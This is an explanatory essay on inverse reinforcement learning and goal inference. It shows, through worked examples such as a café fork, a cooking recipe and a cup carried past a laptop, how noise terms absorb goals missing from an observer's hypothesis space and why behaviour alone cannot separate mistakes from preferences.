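# When the true goal is missing from the candidates: how noise terms in goal inference absorb what an observer cannot explain

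## How does an observer infer a goal, and why does it allow for noise?

In goal inference, an observer watches an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) and works out what it wants from what it does. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because planning leads from a goal to actions and the observer works backwards from the actions to the goal. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step (a cost function is the same with the sign reversed). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that researchers use the method to study animal behaviour and to teach machines from demonstrations. One of the main hopes is to use it to learn human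 preferences from human behaviour.

To infer a goal, an observer first needs a list of candidate goals, called the hypothesis space, and a behavioural model. The model is an assumption about how an agent with a given goal acts, including how often it errs. This allowance for error is necessary, but it can also hide the fact that the true goal is not on the list.

### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied a very plain case: small circles moving through mazes towards one of three marked places. The observer gives each place a prior probability, which is its opinion before the circle moves. It then works out how probable the observed moves would be if the circle were heading for that place. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

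P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the observer rescales the results so that they add up to one. A goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

Most applications have more than three candidate goals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh care about when they choose a route. They described each stretch of road by its features, meaning measurable aspects that a goal can value: the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes, and the kind of turn. Each candidate goal was a way of weighting those features. This hypothesis space is infinite but still narrow, because it includes every trade-off among the listed features but no goal that depends on an unlisted one.

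### Three models of how goals produce actions

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three behavioural models, according to Skalse and Abate. Under *optimality*, the agent only ever takes an action that is best for its goal. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. Under *maximal causal entropy*, the agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for choosing unpredictably. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting behaviour, which has the same exponential form, except that 1/α replaces β and the value is a "soft" one that counts future bonuses as well as future rewards.

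β is the noise parameter. To see what it does, take a woman who comes to a fork in the road every morning. Left leads to a café and right to a library, and the observer considers only those two goals. A turn towards the goal is worth 1 and a turn away from it is worth 0. If she wants the café, her chance of turning left is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), and the last column below gives the chance of one particular run of five mornings with four left turns and one right.

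| Behavioural model | Turns left | Turns right | Four lefts, one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 7.7% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.65% |
| Optimality | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and her turns carry no information about her goal. As β grows without limit, the Boltzmann model approaches optimality. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off between these extremes for their mazes. A high β fits the shortest path very well but a wandering path very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

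### One action that does not fit

Suppose the woman does want the café, and the observer sees those four left turns and one right. An observer who assumes she acts optimally must rule out both candidates, because the right turn has probability zero if she wants the café and the left turns have probability zero if she wants the library. That leaves no probability for Bayes' rule to rescale. With β = 1, the same five mornings favour the café by about 20 to 1. With β = 5, which assumes less noise, the ratio is more than three million to one. So even a little noise is enough to keep the observer from ruling out the true goal.

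*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that knows a set of recipes, each of which breaks a task such as "make soup" into smaller steps. An agent picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate, and goes back to cooking. If no soup recipe in the observer's model includes picking up a plate, an earlier type of recogniser that only accepts or rejects goals will reject "make soup", even though everything else the agent did points to soup.

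The remedy is to let the observer insert actions that the recipe does not allow. An inserted action lowers the probability of the observed sequence under "make soup", but not to zero. But the guarantee assumes planning software that can insert such actions and always finds a solution if one exists, and existing implementations work only under restrictions. Without that software, the observer cannot score the soup hypothesis once the plate appears.

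How the observer interprets an odd action depends on how much noise it assumes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. This did not mislead the observer at the fork, because the library explained her turns even less well than the café did. Suppose there is a third candidate, that she wants the café on four mornings and has a book to return on the fifth. This fits all five turns, but the observer initially thought it 49 times less likely than a plain wish for coffee. With β = 1, the observer still prefers the plain café by about 18 to 1 and treats the right turn as an error. With β = 5, it prefers the errand by about 3 to 1 after seeing the same turns.

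Baker and colleagues open with a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that observers didn't know about. They built a model for each explanation. The first gives her one fixed goal, so a detour can only be explained by a low β. The second lets her goal change, and the third lets her have a subgoal. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated paths and rated the three marked goals, and the model with changing goals matched their ratings best. People in this small test seem to have considered a richer set of goals as well as allowing for noise.

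### What the noise stands for

The simplest thing the noise term can cover is a slip. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent evidence that people allow for slips. In its treasure-hunt game, a player could watch another player before moving, at a small cost. A model that combined Boltzmann inverse planning with a weighing of costs tracked how long people chose to watch, with a correlation of 0.83. People watched slightly longer than the model did, and the researchers suggest they may have been allowing for the last move being a mistake. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

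The noise also accounts for limited planning. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relays an argument by Ortega and Braun about an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which of them is good. The best such an agent can do is to choose according to a Boltzmann formula, where β represents the effort available to it. On this reading, the agent's errors are a rational result of its limited effort.

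An agent's choices also depend on things the observer has not measured. In random-utility theory, which economists use to model choices, people pick the option they like best, but their choices look random because an observer cannot see everything they like about it. Inverse reinforcement learning justified noise more loosely. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann formula to avoid assuming an infallible expert, and they interpreted its parameter as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential form to whole routes, again to account for noisy and imperfect behaviour. In a follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, they listed three sources of uncertainty: the agent may know things the observer does not, its decision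 process may itself be random, and chance may affect the results of its actions. They also noted that behaviour may be suboptimal "at least for the features observed by the learner".

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance "and other factors". A driver who goes three streets out of his way to pass his daughter's school does so on purpose, but an observer who considers only road types and turns has to treat the detour as an error.

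### Why a value of β means nothing by itself

Before anyone can read β as a measure of how erratic an agent is, there is a technical snag to clear away. When a goal is a set of weights on features, the formula contains β and the weights only as a product, as one can see in the version that *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) gives:

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × weights · features)

(The minus sign is there because the weights measure costs.) Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the product unchanged. At the fork, a gap in value of 1 with β = 1 gives a 73.1% chance of turning left, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. An observer therefore could not distinguish a woman who cares mildly about coffee and rarely slips from one who cares twice as much and slips more readily, however many mornings they watched.

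The ambiguity does not affect the goal itself. Skalse and Abate prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the ranking of all possible ways of acting unchanged. But the ambiguity does matter for β. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a formula, which divides by β, for recovering how much better one action is than another from an agent's choice probabilities. An observer that assumes half the true β will therefore infer differences in value twice as large as the real ones.

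Before the observer can say that an agent with β = 5 is more reliable than one with β = 1, it has to fix the size of the weights, for instance by requiring that their squares add up to one. It also has to fix the units of the features, since distance in centimetres gives numbers a hundred times larger than distance in metres. The 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues has no β, so the size of the weights also determines how reliable the driver is. Weights close to zero describe a driver who picks routes almost at random, and very large weights describe one who hardly ever errs.

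### Two different errors

An observer can go wrong because its list of candidate goals is wrong or because its model of how agents behave is wrong. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) states an assumption about each for a simulated town with 24 places to visit. It assumes that the set of possible goals and beliefs is fixed and known, and that agents are approximately rational, meaning that an agent with a destination follows a nearly shortest path to it. Both assumptions hold by construction in the simulator, where a Boltzmann observer with a tuned β predicts nearly as well as possible. Outside a simulator, either assumption can fail while the other holds.

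A *missing goal* is a true goal, or a feature it depends on, that lies outside the hypothesis space. Even if the agent behaves exactly as the behavioural model assumes, including the amount of noise, the observer has no correct goal to choose.

A *misspecified behavioural model* is a wrong assumption about how goals produce actions. Skalse and Abate isolate this error by including every reward function that the states and actions can express among the candidates, so only the link from goal to behaviour can be wrong. They think some such error is unavoidable with people, and cite measured differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

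Ziebart and colleagues give a small example in which the true goal is among the candidates, but the observer still goes wrong because it has the wrong model of how the agent chooses. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. An agent that chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third. An agent that chooses at each junction takes the separate route with probability one half and each of the other two with probability one quarter. Suppose an observer assumes the first kind of agent but watches the second. It sees the separate route twice as often as either of the others and wrongly concludes that the agent prefers it.

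Either error, or neither, could explain why the observer didn't expect the cook to pick up the plate. Perhaps the cook did it absent-mindedly, which is the kind of action the noise term is meant to cover. Perhaps this cook always warms a plate when making soup and the observer's recipes leave that out, so the behavioural model is wrong. Or perhaps the cook is also laying the table, and that goal is missing from the list. The method of Zhang and colleagues treats all three cases the same way, by counting the action as an inserted one and slightly lowering the probability of "make soup".

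## What does the observer conclude when the true goal is not among its candidates?

Suppose the cook who picked up the plate was laying the table, but the observer's list of candidate goals doesn't include that one. After one evening, the observer can explain the action as a slip. But the observer keeps watching, and the cook lays the table every evening. More evidence normally helps because it makes the true goal more probable relative to the others. Here the true goal has a prior of zero, so more evidence can only change how the wrong goals rank.

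### Convergence to the closest candidate

Statisticians studied this problem for statistical models in general long before anyone applied the results to goals. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that even if none of the candidates is true, the observer's probability still concentrates, under certain conditions, on a particular set of candidates, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the probability concentrates around the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

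This divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts what the agent does. For each action, divide its true probability P by the probability Q that the candidate gives it, and take the logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each action by how often it really occurs:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(action) × ln[P(action) / Q(action)]

The divergence is zero only if the candidate gives every action its true probability. It is large if the candidate gives a low probability to an action that happens often, and infinite if it gives zero probability to an action that ever happens.

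Bayes' rule favours a small divergence because it multiplies a candidate's probability by the likelihood of each new action. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions, and over n actions the average takes over. If two candidates start out equally probable, the odds for candidate 1 against candidate 2 come to roughly

odds ≈ exp(n × (D₂ − D₁))

Given enough actions, even a small difference between the divergences therefore makes the observer almost certain of the candidate with the smaller one. This happens even if D₁ is large, meaning that candidate 1 predicts badly, as long as candidate 2 predicts worse.

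Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires independent observations from a fixed distribution, a prior that gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best candidate, and at least one candidate with a finite divergence. The observer that assumed optimal behaviour at the fork in the road did not meet the last condition, because it had ruled out both goals and had nothing left to converge to. A Boltzmann model with a finite β gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite. The noise term that keeps one odd action from ruling out the true goal therefore also ensures that the observer has a wrong goal to converge to when the true one is missing.

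Many observers look for the single estimate that makes the data most probable instead of tracking a whole distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, found that when the model is misspecified, this estimate also converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted, and the standard statistical tests are invalid. So an observer can have a stable estimate, with narrow error bars, of a goal that the agent does not have.

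The observer's conclusions are harder to predict if it acts on what it has learned, because its observations no longer come from one fixed distribution. For example, a robot that starts carrying cups the way it thinks its owner likes will change which corrections it receives. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such learners and point out that their actions sometimes never settle down.

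### One hundred choices about a cup

An agent carries a cup across a room 100 times, choosing between two paths each time. It wants only to keep the cup away from a person sitting there, so it always takes the path farther from the person. The observer hasn't considered this goal. It measures one feature, the cup's distance from a laptop, and considers two goals: keeping the cup away from the laptop (a weight of +1) and bringing it close (a weight of −1).

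On every trip, one path is one unit farther from the laptop than the other. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent with weight w takes the farther path with probability exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + 1). The actual agent chooses its path for the sake of the person. Let k be the number of trips on which that path is also the one farther from the laptop. Since the agent is indifferent to the laptop, k depends only on where the person and the laptop happen to be.

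The observer now looks for the value of β × weight that makes the 100 choices most probable. This is the value at which the model predicts the share that the observer actually saw, k/100. Solving for it gives

β × weight = ln(k / (100 − k))

The last column below shows how many times more probable the fitted model makes the choices than a series of coin tosses would.

| k | Fitted β × weight | Advantage over coin tosses |
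|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | none |
| 55 | 0.20 | 1.65 times |
| 90 | 2.20 | about 10^16 times |
| 100 | grows without bound | approaches 10^30 times |

At k = 50, β is 0 and the observer concludes that the agent chooses at random. The noise term accounts for all of the agent's behavior, even though the agent made no mistakes.

At k = 90, the observer concludes that the agent wants the cup away from the laptop and slips one time in ten. This fits the data fairly well, and an agent with this goal and this β would produce the same count on average. The choices are about 10^14 times more probable under the missing goal, but the observer can't make that comparison because the goal isn't on its list. If k were 10, it would conclude just as firmly that the agent likes to bring cups close to laptops.

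At k = 100, β has no best value because any increase improves the fit. The observer concludes that the agent protects laptops flawlessly, and none of the agent's actions give it a reason to doubt this.

The agent has the same goal and is equally reliable in all of these cases. The furniture determines whether the observer attributes the agent's behavior to noise, finds a wrong goal plausible, or becomes certain of a wrong goal.

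A single observer can also move from one of these conclusions to another. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The observer assumes that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. An optimal agent would either do the task on the first day or never do it, so after six days of waiting the observer is very confident that Alice doesn't care about it. When she does the work on the last possible day, the observer's estimate of how much she cares jumps back to about where it started, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise.

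Alice's goal was among the candidates, but the observer's model of her behaviour was misspecified because it left out hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the present. A second observer that allowed for it never became confident that Alice didn't care. The first observer still behaved just as it would have if her goal had been missing. It was confident in a false conclusion while that conclusion fitted her behaviour, then attributed the mismatch to noise when it no longer did.

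### Fixing β in advance or fitting it

So far the observer at the cup has estimated β from the choices. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes fixing β in advance as the usual practice. Fixing it makes a large difference when the known feature explains very little.

Each choice that favours the laptop multiplies the odds for the +1 goal by e^β, and each of the other choices divides them by e^β. When k = 55, ten more choices favour the laptop than don't, so if the two goals start out equally probable, the final odds are e^(10β). With β fixed at 2.2, the odds are e^22, or about 3.6 billion to 1. With β fitted at 0.20, they are e^2, or about 7 to 1.

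The factor of billions comes from comparing two goals that both explain the choices badly. With β fixed at 2.2, the +1 goal predicts about 90 choices in favour of the laptop and the −1 goal predicts about 10. The observer saw 55, which is far from both but nearer to 90. The divergence between the observed choices and the prediction is 0.41 per choice for the +1 goal and 0.63 for the −1 goal. Over 100 choices, the difference of 0.22 adds up to 22, so the +1 goal makes the choices about e^22 times more probable than the −1 goal does. A coin toss has a divergence of 0.005 and would make the choices about e^40 times more probable than the +1 goal does, but an observer with a fixed β doesn't have a coin toss among its hypotheses.

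A value of 55 is not unusual. Suppose the person and the laptop are placed independently, so that on each trip the path farther from the person has an even chance of also being farther from the laptop. Then k will be at least 55 or at most 45 in about 37% of runs. In those runs, an observer that fixes β at 2.2 will reach odds of billions to one about a feature that has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

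Watching for longer makes this worse. After 10,000 trips, a split of 5,050 to 4,950 is just as likely to arise by chance. With β fixed at 2.2, the odds are then e^220 to 1. A fitted β drops to 0.02, which keeps the odds at about 7 to 1. With a fixed β, the two goals are equally far from the truth, and the observer swings between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other as the running count drifts. Berk's 1966 paper gives an example where the probability also never settles. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions under which the probability does gather at a single point even though the model is wrong, and found that exponential models are well behaved. A two-way choice with an adjustable β × weight is an exponential model, and the single best value of that product here is 0.

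Bobu and colleagues fit β without committing to one value. Their robot keeps a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of a goal and a β. In the cup example with k = 55, this gives odds of about 5 to 1 if all values of β start out equally plausible. They call the fitted β the robot's situational confidence, and treat a low value as a sign that none of its candidate goals explains the person's behaviour.

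But fitting β does not always make the observer more cautious. At k = 90 it gives the same answer as a fixed β of 2.2. At k = 100 it makes the observer less cautious, because an observer with a fixed β still expects the agent to go against the laptop one time in ten, while an observer with a fitted β no longer expects it at all. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If a person wants something outside the robot's hypothesis space but the robot can still explain their input fairly well, it will mistake the missing goal for slight noise.

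### How much turns into noise and how much into a wrong weight

The agent with the cup doesn't care about the laptop at all, but more often an agent will care about both the features the observer measures and others it doesn't. Econometricians have a formula for this case, since they often have to explain people's choices without knowing everything that influenced them. The formula goes back to Yatchew and Griliches's *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985). A probit model is similar to the Boltzmann model for two options, but its noise follows a normal distribution.

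Let x be how much farther from the laptop one path is than the other, and let z be the same difference for the person's body. The agent gives them weights a and c. It takes the first path if

a·x + c·z + ε > 0

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The observer knows about x but not about z. To see what it will infer, split z into a part that goes along with x and a remainder r that is independent of it:

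z = δx + r

Here δ is the amount by which z tends to change when x changes by one unit. Putting this into the agent's rule gives

(a + cδ)·x + (c·r + ε) > 0

To the observer, this looks like an agent that gives the laptop a weight of a + cδ and has noise of c·r + ε. If s is the standard deviation of r, the standard deviation of this noise is sqrt(1 + c²s²). But the probit model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 1. Dividing everything by the larger standard deviation gives the weight that the observer ends up with:

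fitted weight = (a + cδ) / sqrt(1 + c²s²)

This is exact if r is normally distributed. The numerator reflects misfit, because the observer credits the laptop with whatever part of the missing goal is correlated with it. The rest of the missing goal adds noise, which increases the denominator and shrinks the weight. This second effect is absorption. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, call the two effects confounding and rescaling.

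If the two distances are unrelated (δ = 0), the fitted weight is a / sqrt(1 + c²s²), which is still too small. Greene, in *Binary Outcomes and Discrete Choices*, contrasts this with linear regression, where leaving out an unrelated variable does not bias the other weights. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, in linear regression, an observer can also wrongly assume normally distributed errors and still recover the right relationship.

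Cramer (2006) measured the shrinkage in a simulation in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*. He generated 100 samples of 3,000 choices each from a logit model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options, with a weight of 1 on each of two unrelated features. When he left one feature out, the estimated weight on the other fell to 0.66. The formula, adjusted for the logit model's larger noise, predicts 0.70. Cramer attributes the rest of the drop to the shape of the noise, which now includes the omitted feature and no longer matches what the model assumes. In the worst case he tried, where the omitted feature had only two values, the weight fell to 0.61.

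Pure absorption does limited damage. If the observer knows several features and the omitted one is unrelated to all of them, the weights it infers for the known features shrink by about the same factor, which in the Boltzmann model is the same as lowering β. The observer gets the trade-offs between the known features right but underestimates how reliably the agent pursues them.

Misfit can change the trade-offs the observer infers. Suppose the agent cares equally about keeping the cup away from the laptop and keeping it low over the table, with a weight of 1 on each, and twice as much about keeping it away from the person. The observer doesn't know about the person. If the distance from the person is unrelated to the other two features and s = 1, the observer infers a weight of 0.45 for both the laptop and the table. If the distance from the person tends to increase with the distance from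 the laptop, with δ = 0.5 and the same s, the observer infers 0.89 for the laptop and 0.45 for the table. It then thinks the agent cares twice as much about the laptop as about the table.

The original agent, which always protects the person and ignores the laptop, is the extreme case. Setting a to 0 and letting c go to infinity reduces the formula to δ/s, which no longer depends on the agent. The fitted weight is zero if the two distances are unrelated, and goes to infinity as the remainder r goes to zero. A value of 1.28 corresponds to k = 90. The Boltzmann fit gave 2.20 for the same choices, mainly because its noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1 in the probit model.

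The two effects can also cancel out. With a, c and s all equal to 1 and δ = 0.41, misfit raises the weight by as much as absorption lowers it. The fitted weight is then 1, which is correct for the laptop even though the observer has overlooked half of what the agent cares about. Karlson and colleagues warn researchers about this coincidence. A variable may be related to the other weights in a model even if adding it leaves them unchanged.

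### When the room changes

An observer with a wrong goal can predict quite well in the situations it learned from. To check this, Cramer calculated how much a small change in the known feature would alter the probability of a choice, averaged over the whole sample. The average was 0.129 with or without the second feature in the model. Leaving out the second feature reduced the known feature's weight, but it also moved the predicted probabilities closer to 50%, where a small change has the most effect, and the two shifts cancelled out. Karlson and colleagues, who also consider correlated features, dispute that this holds in general and argue that such averages can be highly sensitive to rescaling. Even where it does hold, the result applies only to the situations in the sample.

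In a new situation, the known and omitted features may be related differently. Suppose someone moves the laptop across the room, so that the path farther from the person is now also farther from the laptop on only 10 trips in 100. The agent still takes the path farther from the person. An observer that learned in the old room at k = 90 still predicts that the agent will take the path farther from the laptop 90% of the time, so the path it expects is the wrong one on 90 trips out of 100.

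A smaller change can also do harm. A common score for predictions is the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened. On this score, the observer that learned at k = 90 beats a coin toss only if the agent's choices favour the laptop more than about 73% of the time. An observer that learned at k = 50 has β = 0 and predicts 50% in any room, so its predictions are of little use but never confidently wrong.

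The agent that cares about the laptop, the table and the person gives a milder comparison. If the person leaves the room, only the laptop and the table matter. When offered a path that is one unit farther from the laptop but 1.5 units higher over the table, the agent takes it about 31% of the time. The observer with weights of 0.45 and 0.45 predicts about 41%, which is too close to 50% but correctly below it. The observer with weights of 0.89 and 0.45 predicts 59%, wrongly concluding that the agent prefers this path.

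If the observer is a robot that will carry the cup itself, a low β helps only if the robot takes it into account when deciding what to do. Fitting β at k = 55 reduces the odds for the laptop goal from billions to one to only 7 to 1, but that goal is still the most probable. A robot that simply acts on the most probable goal will steer the cup away from the laptop in either case, and past the person if the path leads there.

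Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a wrong goal predicts behaviour almost perfectly. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A system that models the plan could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the first system. Someone who used the first system to decide how to help this person would presumably give them more boring tasks. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a closer look at the behaviour would favour the true goal, since a person who is studying for an exam does it differently from one who studies for fun. They find this reasonable but not decisive, because simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models that represent the underlying mechanism. In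 language modelling, for example, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words did better than models built on grammatical trees.

More varied observations would show the observer that its inferred goal is wrong without revealing the true one. Suppose the observer from k = 90 watches 100 more trips in the rearranged room and fits all the trips together. The agent has chosen the laptop's side 90 times in the old room and 10 times in the new one, or 100 times out of 200, so the fitted β is 0. Bobu and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale, where each input from a person might suit some candidate but eventually no candidate can explain them all. The observer has given up its false belief about laptops, but its estimate is now the same as if it had watched an agent that chose its paths at random.

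## Can behaviour alone separate a missing goal from an erratic agent?

An observer that mistakes a missing goal for randomness could add more candidate goals. But if it allows every possible reward function, with a separate number for each action in each situation, it will always find a goal that fits the behaviour, even if the agent is only making mistakes.

### A goal for any behaviour

Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in situation s, and that none of these probabilities is zero. Pick any β above zero and define

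Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) / β

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × E[max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over the possible next situations. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. A Boltzmann agent with reward function R and noise parameter β behaves exactly like the agent the observer watched.

Substituting Q into the Boltzmann formula turns exp(βQ) into π(a|s), and these probabilities already add up to one, so the formula returns π. Q is also the correct value of each action under R. Rearranging the second line shows that Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, and because γ is below 1, only one Q satisfies this equation.

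Suppose the woman at the fork wants the café every morning but tends to miss the turning in fog. She turns left on 90% of clear mornings and 10% of foggy ones, and half of all mornings are foggy. Overall, she turns left as often as right, so an observer that considers only a constant wish for the café or the library fits a β of 0 and concludes that she chooses at random.

An observer that allows every reward function can apply the formula with β = 1. Her turn doesn't affect the next day's weather, so the future term is the same for both turns. R is therefore higher for left by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in clear weather, and higher for right by the same amount in fog. This observer concludes that she prefers the library when it is foggy. It treats her mistake as a goal, whereas the observer with the narrow list treated her wish for coffee as noise. As before, any other β would fit equally well, with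 the differences in R rescaled.

Many other reward functions fit equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described all of them for agents that follow the maximal causal entropy model. In the notation used here, they are

R(s,a) = ln π(a|s) / β + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

where v(s), the value of being in each situation, can be anything at all. With n situations and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. For the woman at the fork, with two kinds of weather and two turns, her behaviour fixes two numbers out of four.

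### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let the behavioural model vary as well as the goal. They call this model a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, including any mistakes and biases. The observer must split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their policies are deterministic, so suppose the woman always turns left in clear weather and right in fog. Every row below predicts all of her turns correctly.

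| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Heads for what she likes, but misses the turning in fog | Likes the café |
| Always heads for what she likes | Likes the café in clear weather and the library in fog |
| Turns by habit, whatever she likes | Values everything at 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each turn she makes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each turn she makes, 0 for any other |
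| Heads for what she dislikes, but misses the turning in fog | Dislikes the café |

The top row describes an erratic agent, and the second describes a goal missing from the short list. The next three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate splits, which anyone can construct from the policy without understanding the agent. The bottom row negates both the planner and the reward of the top row, and the same change works on any split.

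Watching the agent for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and they prove that any reward function can still be paired with any policy, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce any behaviour. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, the agent's behaviour cannot rule out a reward function under which the assistant loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant.

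### Why simplicity does not pick out the true split

Most rows in the table look contrived, but a preference for simple explanations would do little to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a few extra lines turn any program for a split into a program for the policy, and the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest split. A few lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate splits, so those three are almost as simple as a split can be. Negating a split takes only two minus signs, so "likes the café" and "dislikes the café" are about equally simple.

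They also conjecture that a human's true split is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a true planner would have to include the size of every such effect. If the conjecture is false, the true split only ties with the degenerate ones, so simplicity doesn't single it out in either case.

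Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true split takes a single character. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a split's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. Two minus signs could therefore make the negated split much less probable than the true one. But negating a split twice returns the original, so in another language the true split could be the one that needs the extra minus signs. The agent's behaviour gives the observer no reason to prefer either language.

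Two other remedies also fail. Taking running time into account leaves the degenerate splits about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate splits but allows mixtures of them. It also allows the negated split, whose planner and reward function are as complex as those of the original.

### Assumptions about how people err

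The observers in the earlier examples ruled out most of the possibilities in this table by assuming a Boltzmann agent with a β of at least zero. The agent carrying the cup took the path farther from the laptop on 90 trips out of 100. If β could be negative, a wish to bring cups close to laptops, with β = −2.2, would explain these choices exactly as well as a wish to keep them away, with β = 2.2. Observing behaviour cannot justify the assumption that people tend to choose what they like, but few would dispute it.

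Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they respond to the problem by looking for a small set of them that would let the observer infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Even methods that learn people's biases from data have to start from a normative assumption.

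A single assumption can change what an observer infers. The second observer that Steinhardt and Evans simulated allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which was enough to keep it from concluding that the procrastinating Alice didn't care about her paper. For the woman at the fork, assuming that fog affects what people can see and not what they want would pick out the top row of the table. But the same assumption would mislead the observer about someone who prefers the library in fog and behaves in exactly the same way.

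The observer could also look inside the agent. In another example by Armstrong and Mindermann, a different Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and she calls when her opponent Bob bets as if he had the only hand that could beat it. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If the observer could read her decision procedure, it would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. But the observer would first have to know what each quantity in the procedure stands for, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

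### The same problem in game theory

Economists reached a similar result by studying laboratory games, where they know the payoffs instead of inferring them and have to explain why people don't always choose the best action. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that each player adds a random error to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. Players also take each other's errors into account. With one common error distribution, this gives the Boltzmann formula.

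Quantal response equilibrium fitted so many experiments well that some researchers wanted it to replace the standard equilibrium model as a benchmark. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much evidence the good fit provided. They proved that for any single game, and any behaviour in which every action has some probability, some distribution of errors makes the model fit perfectly. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent of each other, provided their distributions can differ between actions. It also holds if the errors must have the same distribution for every action but can depend on each other.

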